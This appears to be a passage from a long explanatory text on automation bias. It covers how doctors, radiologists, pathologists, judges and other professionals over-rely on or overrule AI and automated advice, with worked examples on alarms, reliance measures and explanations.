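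### Responsibility and practice

People also make less effort when they share a task. In an experiment Skitka describes, people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and members of three-person groups made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. Sharing a task with a machine may have the same effect. In the flight simulation, students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" tended to make more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But they answered this question after the flights, so some may have been explaining errors they already suspected they had made.

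Adding a second person does not necessarily reduce these errors. In a follow-up with 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, with both members of a pair responsible for monitoring. With or without a partner, students on average overlooked about two of the six events that the aid missed and followed three of its six wrong instructions. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so the study tested a busy second person, which is the kind that hospitals and police forces usually have.

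The effect of accountability is less clear. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots answerable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But the pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after the experiment, so it may simply show that careful pilots both check more and feel more responsible.

Some people follow a machine to protect themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers in which many respondents did not think tools for predicting reoffending were particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because this reduced the professional risk of their decisions. A judge who uses a tool for this reason is not biased in its favour, and better information about its accuracy would not change what she does.

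Over months and years, reliance also weakens the skill needed to check the machine. Bainbridge observed that an experienced operator adjusts an industrial process in a few smooth steps, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots the target in both directions. An expert who has spent years only watching the machine may perform like a beginner. He will have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. He will also lack a sense of what the process has been doing, which manual operators used to build up by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift.

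The loss of skill may not show for a generation. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise. A doctor who has always had a sepsis alarm may likewise have had little practice at recognising the patients it misses.

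### Compliance and reliance

Staff can trust an alarm when it sounds and distrust it when it is silent, or the reverse. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, therefore separate **compliance**, the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, from **reliance**, the tendency to refrain from acting as long as it does not. (In the rest of the literature, and elsewhere in this text, "reliance" covers both.)

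How readily staff respond to an alarm should depend on its PPV, and how far they relax when it is silent should depend on its **negative predictive value**, the share of unflagged patients who are in fact well. For the invented alarm, the PPV is 16% and the negative predictive value is 98.6% (8,730 of 8,850). The second figure is much higher mainly because 97% of all patients are well.

False alarms mainly erode compliance. A nurse who has found nothing wrong after five alarms responds more slowly to the sixth. If staff come to ignore half of the alarms, true and false alike, the alarms lead them to act for only 90 of the 300 ill patients instead of 180. The system's effective sensitivity then drops from 60% to 30%, although the software is unchanged.

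Missed events mainly reduce people's reliance on an alarm. People who know that it misses faults go back to watching the instruments themselves, at the expense of their other work. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eye movements of people flying a simulated drone with no aid, a perfect aid, or an aid that was only 60% reliable and prone either to false alarms or to misses. In related drone experiments, people handled system failures worse when the aid was prone to false alarms, and did worse on their other tasks when it was prone to misses.

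Compliance and reliance are not fully independent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that misses reduced only reliance but false alarms reduced both, probably because people notice false alarms more easily. The nurse learns within minutes that an alarm was false, but she may never hear that a patient who deteriorated two days later had set off no alarm. Because she sees many of the false alarms and few of the misses, her compliance may fall too far while her reliance stays too high.

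The threshold calculation in the earlier sections assumed that staff respond to every alarm. If a lower threshold causes many more false alarms and staff start ignoring some alarms, the hospital can end up treating fewer ill patients than before.

### A reviewer who does worse with the alarm

Suppose a reviewer at the invented hospital examines all 10,000 patients without the alarm's help and recognises 70% of the 300 who are ill. She misses 90, compared with 120 for the alarm alone. The two together will miss fewer than either alone only if she examines the patients the alarm has not flagged carefully enough. In the table, she accepts every alarm, so she catches the 180 ill patients it flags.

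| Share of the 120 unflagged ill patients she recognises | Caught in total | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (as careful as before) | 264 | 36 |
| 50% | 240 | 60 |
| 25% | 210 | 90 |
| 20% | 204 | 96 |
| 0% | 180 | 120 |

Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 70% of 300 patients with a disease, so she misses 90. An alarm then flags 60% of the 300, and she catches everyone it flags. If she catches only 20% of the 120 patients it doesn't flag, she misses 96, six more than she would have missed without the alarm. She breaks even at 25%. A supplier who combined the reviewer's 70% and the alarm's 60% as if they were independent would promise 36 missed patients, which holds only if the absence of an alarm has no effect on her review.

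If the patients the alarm misses are also hard for her to recognise, and she would have spotted only half of them on her own, at least 60 patients will be missed.

Skitka's experiment gives a rough idea of how much attention people withdraw. Students noticed 97% of the relevant events without the aid and 59% with it, a drop of about two-fifths. The same proportional drop would take the reviewer from 70% to about 43%, and she would miss 69 patients. That is fewer than the 90 she would miss alone, though the improvement is well short of what the supplier promised. The alarm would increase the total number of missed cases only if she became considerably less attentive than the students did.

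Accepting every alarm also causes commission errors. Suppose that, working alone, she would wrongly treat 485 (5%) of the 9,700 patients who are not ill. If a missed case counts as nine times as bad as a needless treatment, her net benefit is 210 − 485 ÷ 9, or about 156 true cases. If she instead accepts all 970 false alarms and recognises 20% of the unflagged ill patients, it is at most 204 − 970 ÷ 9, or about 96. Most of the loss comes from false alarms that she would have dismissed if she had examined the patients herself.

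A hospital that records only the results with the alarm cannot detect any of this. It would see that the reviewer caught 204 of 300 patients with the alarm, more than the alarm catches alone, and conclude that she improves on it. The hospital also needs to know how many she would catch without the alarm.

### When following the machine is reasonable

An error made with a machine's help is not necessarily a sign of automation bias. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) refers to operators' "apparent over-reliance", and the word "apparent" is justified. Suppose a reviewer is right about 80% of yes-or-no cases and a machine about 90%, and that they err independently. In 100 cases, they disagree about 26. The machine is right in 18 of these and the reviewer in 8, so she does best to follow the machine if she knows nothing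 else. This halves her errors from 20 to 10, even though she abandons a correct judgement in 8 cases, so those 8 cases should not be counted as automation bias.

But if she knows that the machine does worse than she does on a certain kind of case, such as transplant patients, she should keep her own view when its output differs from it on such a case.

The fault therefore has to be judged by the information a person had or could reasonably have obtained. Jovchevski and colleagues' definition of automation bias requires that contrary evidence was accessible, meaning that someone with the right expertise could have recognised it with proper effort. Evidence in the system that would take unreasonably long to find does not count.

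The Israeli military reportedly used a system called Lavender to produce lists of targets in Gaza, and analysts are said to have approved some targets within seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. On this view, whoever set the pace is responsible, and telling the analysts to be more vigilant would not address the cause.

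They also distinguish *weak* automation bias, in which a person follows the machine without looking at the contrary evidence, from *strong* automation bias, in which the person looks at that evidence and follows the machine anyway. They regard the weak form as a kind of negligence. The strong form is more puzzling, and a sceptic might call it merely sensible deference by people who doubt their own judgement. In reply, they give the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular income is creditworthy but isn't sure. The scoring system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that its data include too few people with such incomes, but he follows it because it has usually been right.

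The example is convincing because the officer knew of a specific reason to doubt the score. But Jovchevski and colleagues go further, holding that a user's confidence in her own judgement has no bearing on whether her trust in a system is well calibrated. That may be true of trust in the system alone, but the decision to defer depends on both the system and the user's own judgement, so her confidence is relevant if it tracks her accuracy. If the machine is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer is right 97% of the time when she feels certain but only 60% when she is unsure, she should usually overrule it when certain and follow it when unsure.

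Skitka's experiment avoids this difficulty because the students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong, so it was never reasonable to follow the aid when it contradicted the gauges. Doctors and detectives rarely have a source that is always right, so studies of their work need a measure that separates justified from unjustified deference.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

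Studies of reliance on automation usually have people decide alone, then show them the machine's advice and let them decide again. Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 yes-or-no cases this way. Both get 72 right on their own, and the machine gets 80 right.

| First judgement and advice | Cases | Reviewer A right at the end | Reviewer B right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
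| Reviewer wrong, machine right | 20 | 15 | 9 |
| Reviewer right, machine wrong | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 81 | 81 |

The simplest measure of reliance is how often a person's final decision agrees with the machine, which is 89% for A and 77% for B. This rate does not show whether either person should have agreed more or less often. **Over-reliance** is the share of wrong advice that a person accepts, 14 of 20 for A and 8 of 20 for B. **Under-reliance** is the share of correct advice that a person rejects, 5 of 80 for A and 11 of 80 for B.

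These rates include cases in which the reviewer agreed with the machine from the start and so did not need to rely on it. A stricter pair of measures counts only the cases in which they disagreed. When the machine is right and A is wrong, she switches to its answer 75% of the time. When she is right and the machine is wrong, she keeps her answer 50% of the time. For B, the figures are 45% and 100%. A switches too readily and B not readily enough, but they are equally accurate, so accuracy alone would not show what kind of help each needs. Neither is much more accurate than the machine, although making the right choice in every disagreement would have given 92 correct answers.

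For numerical estimates, researchers often calculate the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the model's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. A doctor who first estimates a risk of 20%, sees a model's estimate of 60% and settles on 30% has a weight of advice of a quarter. This measures how much the model influenced the doctor, who may have been right or wrong to move so little.

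All these measures require people to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, so they may treat it differently than they would at work, where they usually see it straight away.

When the advice comes from a computer, stubbornness like B's is called **algorithm aversion**. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described how people avoid or override an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it demonstrably does better than they do. Parasuraman and Riley had already distinguished *misuse* of automation, or relying on it too much, from *disuse*, or neglecting it when using it would be better. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual control. She saw this as a sign of how much people value their skills, so distrust is not the only cause of disuse.

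High expectations may contribute to both failures. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which most participants initially expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. People who expect an aid to be nearly perfect have little reason to check it, so the first error they notice shocks them. Their trust then drops sharply and recovers slowly.

The same nurse can make both errors. If she has learned to ignore the alarm half the time but still relaxes when it is silent, she acts on 90 of the 180 ill patients it flags and recognises perhaps 24 of the 120 it does not. She misses 186 ill patients, more than twice as many as she would have missed without the alarm.

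## How professionals use AI advice in experiments and at work

The classic experiments on automation bias used pilots and students, with aids that gave simple warnings. Researchers have since tested doctors, pathologists and officer cadets with AI advice on diagnoses, images and targets. Records from courts, hospitals and a child-protection hotline show that people often overrule such advice at work.

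### Planted errors in a diagnosis trial

In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, appeared in NEJM AI in 2026. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

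Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the loss averaged about 28 points on the cases with errors. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who did was probably closer to 40 points.

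Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the 14-point loss is the ordinary effect of wrong information. A wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may also mislead a doctor, and nobody would call that automation bias. The trial can't be used to test this objection because all of its planted errors came from ChatGPT. The researchers would need another group of doctors who get the same errors in the same words, but attributed to an experienced colleague. If that group also lost 14 points, attributing the errors to ChatGPT would have had no additional effect. If it lost only 5, the other 9 would be automation bias in the strict sense.

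A comparison with doctors who had no advice would be more useful to a hospital. The control group had good advice, so the 14-point difference combines the help those doctors received with any harm the errors did to the other group. Doctors with flawed advice may still have done better than they would have with none. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a similar trial in Pakistan, in which trained doctors scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. The misled doctors' 73.3% is far above 42.6%, although the trials may have differed in their cases and grading.

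AI advice probably does harm in the individual cases where it is wrong. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level. A tool can mislead doctors on some cases and still raise their average accuracy, as Skitka's flight aid did for her students.

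If the objection is right and wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source, a course on the weaknesses of language models will not protect them much. These doctors were still vulnerable after 20 hours of such training. But the harm to patients is real whatever the effect is called, and a model can spread an error further than a colleague can, because every doctor who asks about a similar case may get the same wrong answer.

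### The same advice from a machine and a person

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) makes the comparison that the diagnosis trial lacks, though with a different task. In the study, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They had 7 or 10 seconds to answer, then usually received advice and could change their answers. The study randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether a note described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. The comparison group was 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

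Cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time after advice from the AI and 6.1% after advice from the analyst. For the public, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, which supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's view that people give way to advice almost regardless of whether a machine produced it. The support is limited because these rates combine right and wrong advice, and because the source did matter in the full public sample of 9,000, which also included older and less educated people.

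The cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the young members of the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases. On the easier images, which showed enough to settle the question, the cadets also had a lower estimated chance of adopting the AI's wrong answer, at 8.3% compared with 18.2% for the public.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The public scored 52% on the practice rounds, barely better than chance, while the cadets scored 77%. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores, but the cadets had also chosen a military career and answered three years later than the public.

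The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and they treat this as algorithm aversion. The figure is probably misleading. Each of the 236 cadets completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which gives about 524 trials with advice, close to the study's count of 516. The 45% therefore seems to be a share of all these trials, although the advice was right in only about half of them. The researchers also counted advice as followed only if the person switched to it, so a cadet who was right from the start, and whom the AI then confirmed, would be counted as having rejected its advice.

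In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues doubt early reports that Israeli analysts had only seconds to check the targets Lavender proposed. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute Lavender's use to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, who set the confidence threshold and at what level matters more than how attentive the analysts were.

### Suggestions next to an image

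Wrong suggestions had much larger effects on radiologists reading mammograms. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience, and the last column below follows from them:

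| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Right over all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The AI's suggestions were right for 70% of the 40 mammograms. Only the most experienced radiologists matched that accuracy, and the others would have been right more often if they had copied every suggestion.

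As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not compare these results with unaided reading, so the results have the same weakness as those of the diagnosis trial. The good scores in the first column are partly due to the correct suggestions. An error rate of 30% is also far higher than a hospital would accept in a real product. Radiologists might become warier if they met errors that often at work, or check even less if errors were rare.

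AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The radiologists looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so many of these misses began before they had anything to evaluate.

Pathologists have shown more resistance to AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a working AI system. The system was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. With its help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, or from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had only ten seconds per image. Their final estimates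 gave slightly more weight to their own first estimate (0.55) than to the AI's (0.44).

The percentage matters clinically because a common form of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells to give a reliable result. In 67 of the 560 aided readings, the experts followed the AI's advice and moved their estimate across this threshold. This corrected a wrong judgement 29 times and overturned a right one 38 times, or in 7% of readings. The AI therefore improved the estimates on average but did slightly more harm than good at the 25% threshold, which the average error alone would not show.

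The 7% is a share of all readings, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The chance of being misled must have been higher when the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. But some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI, since an expert who reassesses a borderline sample after two weeks will sometimes put it on the other side of 25% anyway. Another round without AI would have shown how often this happens.

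These reversals were as common under time pressure as without it, with 19 in each half of the experiment, but the errors were larger under time pressure. The experts' estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with time pressure and 19 points without it. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

### Pairs that do worse than one partner alone

A person with AI advice can do better than the person alone but still worse than the AI alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, using standard deviations to compare differences across tasks. On average, human-AI pairs scored 0.64 standard deviations above people working alone, but 0.23 below the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

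According to MIT Sloan, where the three researchers work, the pairs did best on tasks at which people outperform the AI and on tasks that involve creating something. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly in 81% of photographs, the AI in 73%, and the two together in 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. Apparently, people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong about it.

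The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. Its successor, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), has grown to 1,955 results. Human-AI pairs still scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but in the 171 results that include the AI's own score, the pairs scored 0.35 below the better partner (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Generative AI has not removed this shortfall and may have increased it, though results vary widely between experiments.

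Better models leave a reviewer fewer errors to correct. Suppose a reviewer is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a model in 95, and that they err independently. They disagree about 23 cases, and the model is right in 19 of these. If the reviewer insists on her own answer in a random half of the disagreements, she replaces 9.5 right answers with wrong ones and corrects 2 errors, on average, which lowers accuracy from the model's 95% to 87.5%. With a model no better than she is, the same habit would not lower accuracy.

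The comparison with the better partner is a strict test, because researchers identify that partner only after seeing the results. A hospital that does not yet know whether its doctors or the model are more accurate on its own patients cannot make that choice in advance. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 analysis and found that most left out features that help people learn, such as telling them afterwards whether their answers were right. Pairs did somewhat better in the studies that gave this feedback, but those studies may have differed in other ways.

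Trials with doctors and language models show the same pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues), 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases in 2023 with or without a model. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) gave 70 doctors the same kind of cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its assessment with the doctor's and comment on the disagreements.

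| | Doctors without the model | Doctors with it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
| The Pakistani trial with an unaided group | 43% | 71% | about 83% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |

The last row is the only one where the difference between the model and the assisted doctors could be due to chance. However, written cases favour the model because someone has already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts, which doctors have to do themselves at work.

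Everett and colleagues credit their better result to the way the doctor and the model worked together, because the unaided doctors and the model alone both scored much as they had in the earlier trial. Part of the gain may simply come from doctors taking a second look at each case. Those who scored 75% had answered alone, and they reached 82% after seeing the model's assessment and revising their answers. In these revisions, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

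The 85% comes from doctors who saw the model's assessment before giving their own. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians who see an AI's recommendation first defer to it more. This deference can raise scores when the model is more accurate than most of its users, but it would have hurt the radiologists who saw wrong suggestions.

When the doctor went first, her diagnoses also influenced the model's. Everett and colleagues sampled 29 cases from each arrangement. The model's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it was given them and in 3% when it was not, so a doctor who took this agreement as confirmation would be counting her own opinion twice.

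### Overruling the machine

In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Experiments on automation bias rarely test whether people reject correct advice, because they give people wrong advice and count how many follow it.

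In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had 180 professional radiologists assess past chest X-rays with and without an AI's predicted probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. On average, seeing the clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy, but seeing the AI's predictions did not.

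The radiologists gave the AI's prediction less weight, relative to their own reading, than correct probabilistic reasoning would. They also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same image. If a radiologist and an AI both react to the same faint shadow, their agreement adds little evidence, and a radiologist who counts it as independent confirmation becomes too confident. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help. This resembles the referral rules described earlier.

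Bail judges often overrule risk scores. It is hard to tell whether they are right to, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have been rearrested if released. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang addressed this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) by comparing strict and lenient judges. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so both groups see similar defendants. The outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges therefore indicate what would have happened to those jailed by strict judges.

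In one study, 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overruled it, and most of these did no better than if they had chosen at random which cases to overrule. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and they seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less to recent dramatic events. The average judge's overrides therefore made decisions worse, but banning all overrides would also have prevented the useful ones.

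Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised study in Dane County, Wisconsin, published in 2023 as *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. In about 1,900 cases, they randomised whether the judge saw a risk score based on the defendant's age, charge and record. The score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what the defendants did afterwards. In a later analysis of the experiment, members of the same team found that the score had not made cash bail decisions more accurate, and that following it automatically would have been less accurate than leaving the decisions to the judge.

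The two sets of findings support opposite conclusions, but they concern different courts and different tools. Dane County's score is a simple points system, so a judge who hears the case can easily know things the score leaves out. A court therefore cannot assume from a study done elsewhere that its judges should follow the score more or less often.

A fault in a child-protection system created something close to a planted-error trial in a real workplace. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers use a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records, to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, the system miscalculated some inputs and displayed wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later worked out the correct scores for *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

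The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They could do this without knowing about the fault because they had heard the caller's account, which the score did not use, and could look up the family's records themselves. The doctors in Qazi's trial could also consult other sources, but their only information about the patient was the written case.

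The Allegheny study compares how often workers followed right and wrong scores. It does not show that they caught every wrong score or that children were safer as a result, and the cases with wrong scores may have been unusual in other ways. Still, it is among the best evidence that people can resist a machine's errors under ordinary working conditions.

Advice at work may also have no visible effect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had received an AI's assessment of the patient with those of doctors who had not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, and they did not differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers take this as evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the AI's conclusions. But the notes would also be similar if the doctors had hardly read the assessments,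 or if the assessments mostly matched what the doctors would have concluded anyway.

### Unaided skill after AI arrives

Some evidence from medicine now supports Bainbridge's worry that operators lose skills they no longer practise. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it for some examinations but not others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

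The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the change and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is large for a measure that predicts how many patients later develop cancer. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had learned to find adenomas without AI.

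The study's design cannot show that AI caused the drop in adenoma detection. No centre went without AI over the same months, so other changes could be responsible. The number of examinations rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those with AI, and busier doctors may search less carefully. The detection rate in examinations with AI was about 25%, also lower than before AI was introduced. This could be because doctors had become less skilled and AI made up only part of the loss, or because the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time for each patient.

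Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less actively when the AI was off. A hospital could reverse that habit faster than a real loss of skill, for instance by scheduling AI-free days in longer blocks.

A better study would introduce AI to centres at different times and compare unaided detection at centres with and without it over the same months. It would need to last long enough to show whether detection recovers when doctors return to working without AI. Even then, it would provide little evidence about trainees who have never worked without AI, and who may be most at risk.

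### When a person's check adds accuracy

A reviewer can improve on a machine's output only by overriding it. In yes-or-no cases where both errors are equally bad, she has to be right in more than half of her overrides. For the hypothetical hospital's alarm, where a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless treatment, she has to be right in more than 90% of the alarms she dismisses.

Suppose acting on an alarm means treating the patient, and a nurse dismisses 500 of the year's 1,150 alarms. Dismissing a false alarm prevents one unit of harm, and dismissing a true alarm causes nine.

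| How well she chooses | Ill patients among the 500 | Share of dismissals that are right | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better than chance | 78 | 84% | −280 |
| Somewhat better | 50 | 90% | 0 |
| Much better | 20 | 96% | +300 |

A nurse who dismisses alarms at random is right 84% of the time, because 84% of alarms are false. An audit that counted her correct overrides would show an excellent record, although she does more harm than good. Her overrides help only if the share of ill patients among those whose alarms she dismisses is below the 10% decision threshold.

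To pass this test, the nurse needs evidence that the score does not already contain. Rechecking blood results that the model has used well will seldom help much, but seeing that the patient is confused, or learning from a relative that the patient always breathes fast, may help a great deal. The Allegheny workers had the caller's account, the best bail judges seem to have used facts outside the algorithm, and the radiologists in Agarwal's study gained more from the clinical history than from the AI. If the hospital gives the nurse only two minutes and a screen, she cannot gather most of the evidence she could otherwise add.

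A nurse who has information the model lacks can still decide badly if she gives that information too much weight. The bail judges who did worse than the algorithm also saw the defendant and heard the lawyers, and some of what they heard misled them. People learn which details to trust by finding out how their decisions turned out, but a nurse may never hear what became of the patients whose alarms she dismissed.

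The hospital can find out by following up the dismissed alarms. Among 500 dismissals, 20 ill patients can easily be told apart from 78. For a single nurse with 50 dismissals, the equivalent numbers are about 2 and 8, a difference large enough to discuss with her but not to rank her against her colleagues. If the hospital also gives each nurse a list of what happened to the patients whose alarms she dismissed, it supplies the feedback that most of the experiments left out.

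## What explanations do to reliance

A nurse with only two minutes might make better choices about which alarms to dismiss if the screen showed why each one went off. The explanation could be a list of the inputs that raised the score most, a heatmap marking the parts of an image that the output depended on, or a paragraph of written reasons. The hope is that people will notice when the reasons are bad and reject the output.

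Explanations can reveal a model's flaws to people who inspect it before anyone uses it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large number of recorded variables. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was one of its strong predictors. A hospital that knows this can expect the model to go wrong if priests start visiting at other times. A team needs to find such a flaw only once and can take weeks to do it, but a nurse responding to an alarm needs to know within minutes whether that alarm is wrong.

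### What an explanation has to do

An explanation can expose an error only if it reflects what drove the output, a property called **faithfulness**. If the software's explanation lists a high lactate result but most of the score came from the patient's age, a nurse who confirms the lactate has checked something that contributed little to the score.

The explanation also has to look different when the output is wrong. The invented hospital's alarm gives 180 true alarms and 970 false ones. If the explanation looks convincing for 90% of both, the chance of illness stays at 16% when the nurse sees a convincing explanation. If it looks convincing for 90% of the true alarms but only 30% of the false ones, the nurse can dismiss the 697 alarms with unconvincing explanations. Only 18 of those patients (2.6%) are ill, which is below the hospital's 10% threshold.

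Checking the explanation must also take less effort than doing the task without it. If the nurse needs ten minutes to trace the listed inputs through the record, she or he might as well spend that time examining the patient.

Consider a language model that reads the notes of a breathless 70-year-old man and suggests pneumonia, when he really has heart failure. It could support this wrong diagnosis in two ways:

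- "His age, breathlessness and raised white-cell count fit a bacterial pneumonia, which is common in older patients and can worsen quickly."
- "This morning's X-ray report describes a new shadow in the right lower lung."

Everything in the first explanation is true, but it would be just as true of many patients with heart failure, so the doctor can confirm every word and still be misled. The second is false, and she finds this out within a minute when she opens the report and sees that it describes fluid on both sides and no new shadow. The false explanation protects the patient better than the true one because the doctor can use the chart to disprove it.

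### More agreement, right or wrong

When a model is more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, including an explanation they don't read. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the early experiments that seemed to show explanations improve decisions used such models. In one test on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the model 87%, and people with the model's help 75%.

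Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. For the reviews, they paid a bonus for scores above 90%, which nobody could reach by copying the model. Some participants saw only the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words (for the reviews) or a short written argument (for the logic questions).

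On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the model's answer and confidence, they reached 89%, better than either the people or the model alone. When they also saw highlighted words, they reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted its answer more often in both cases. The model was right on 42 of the 50 reviews and wrong on 8, so a gain of one point when it was right cancels a loss of about five points when it was wrong.

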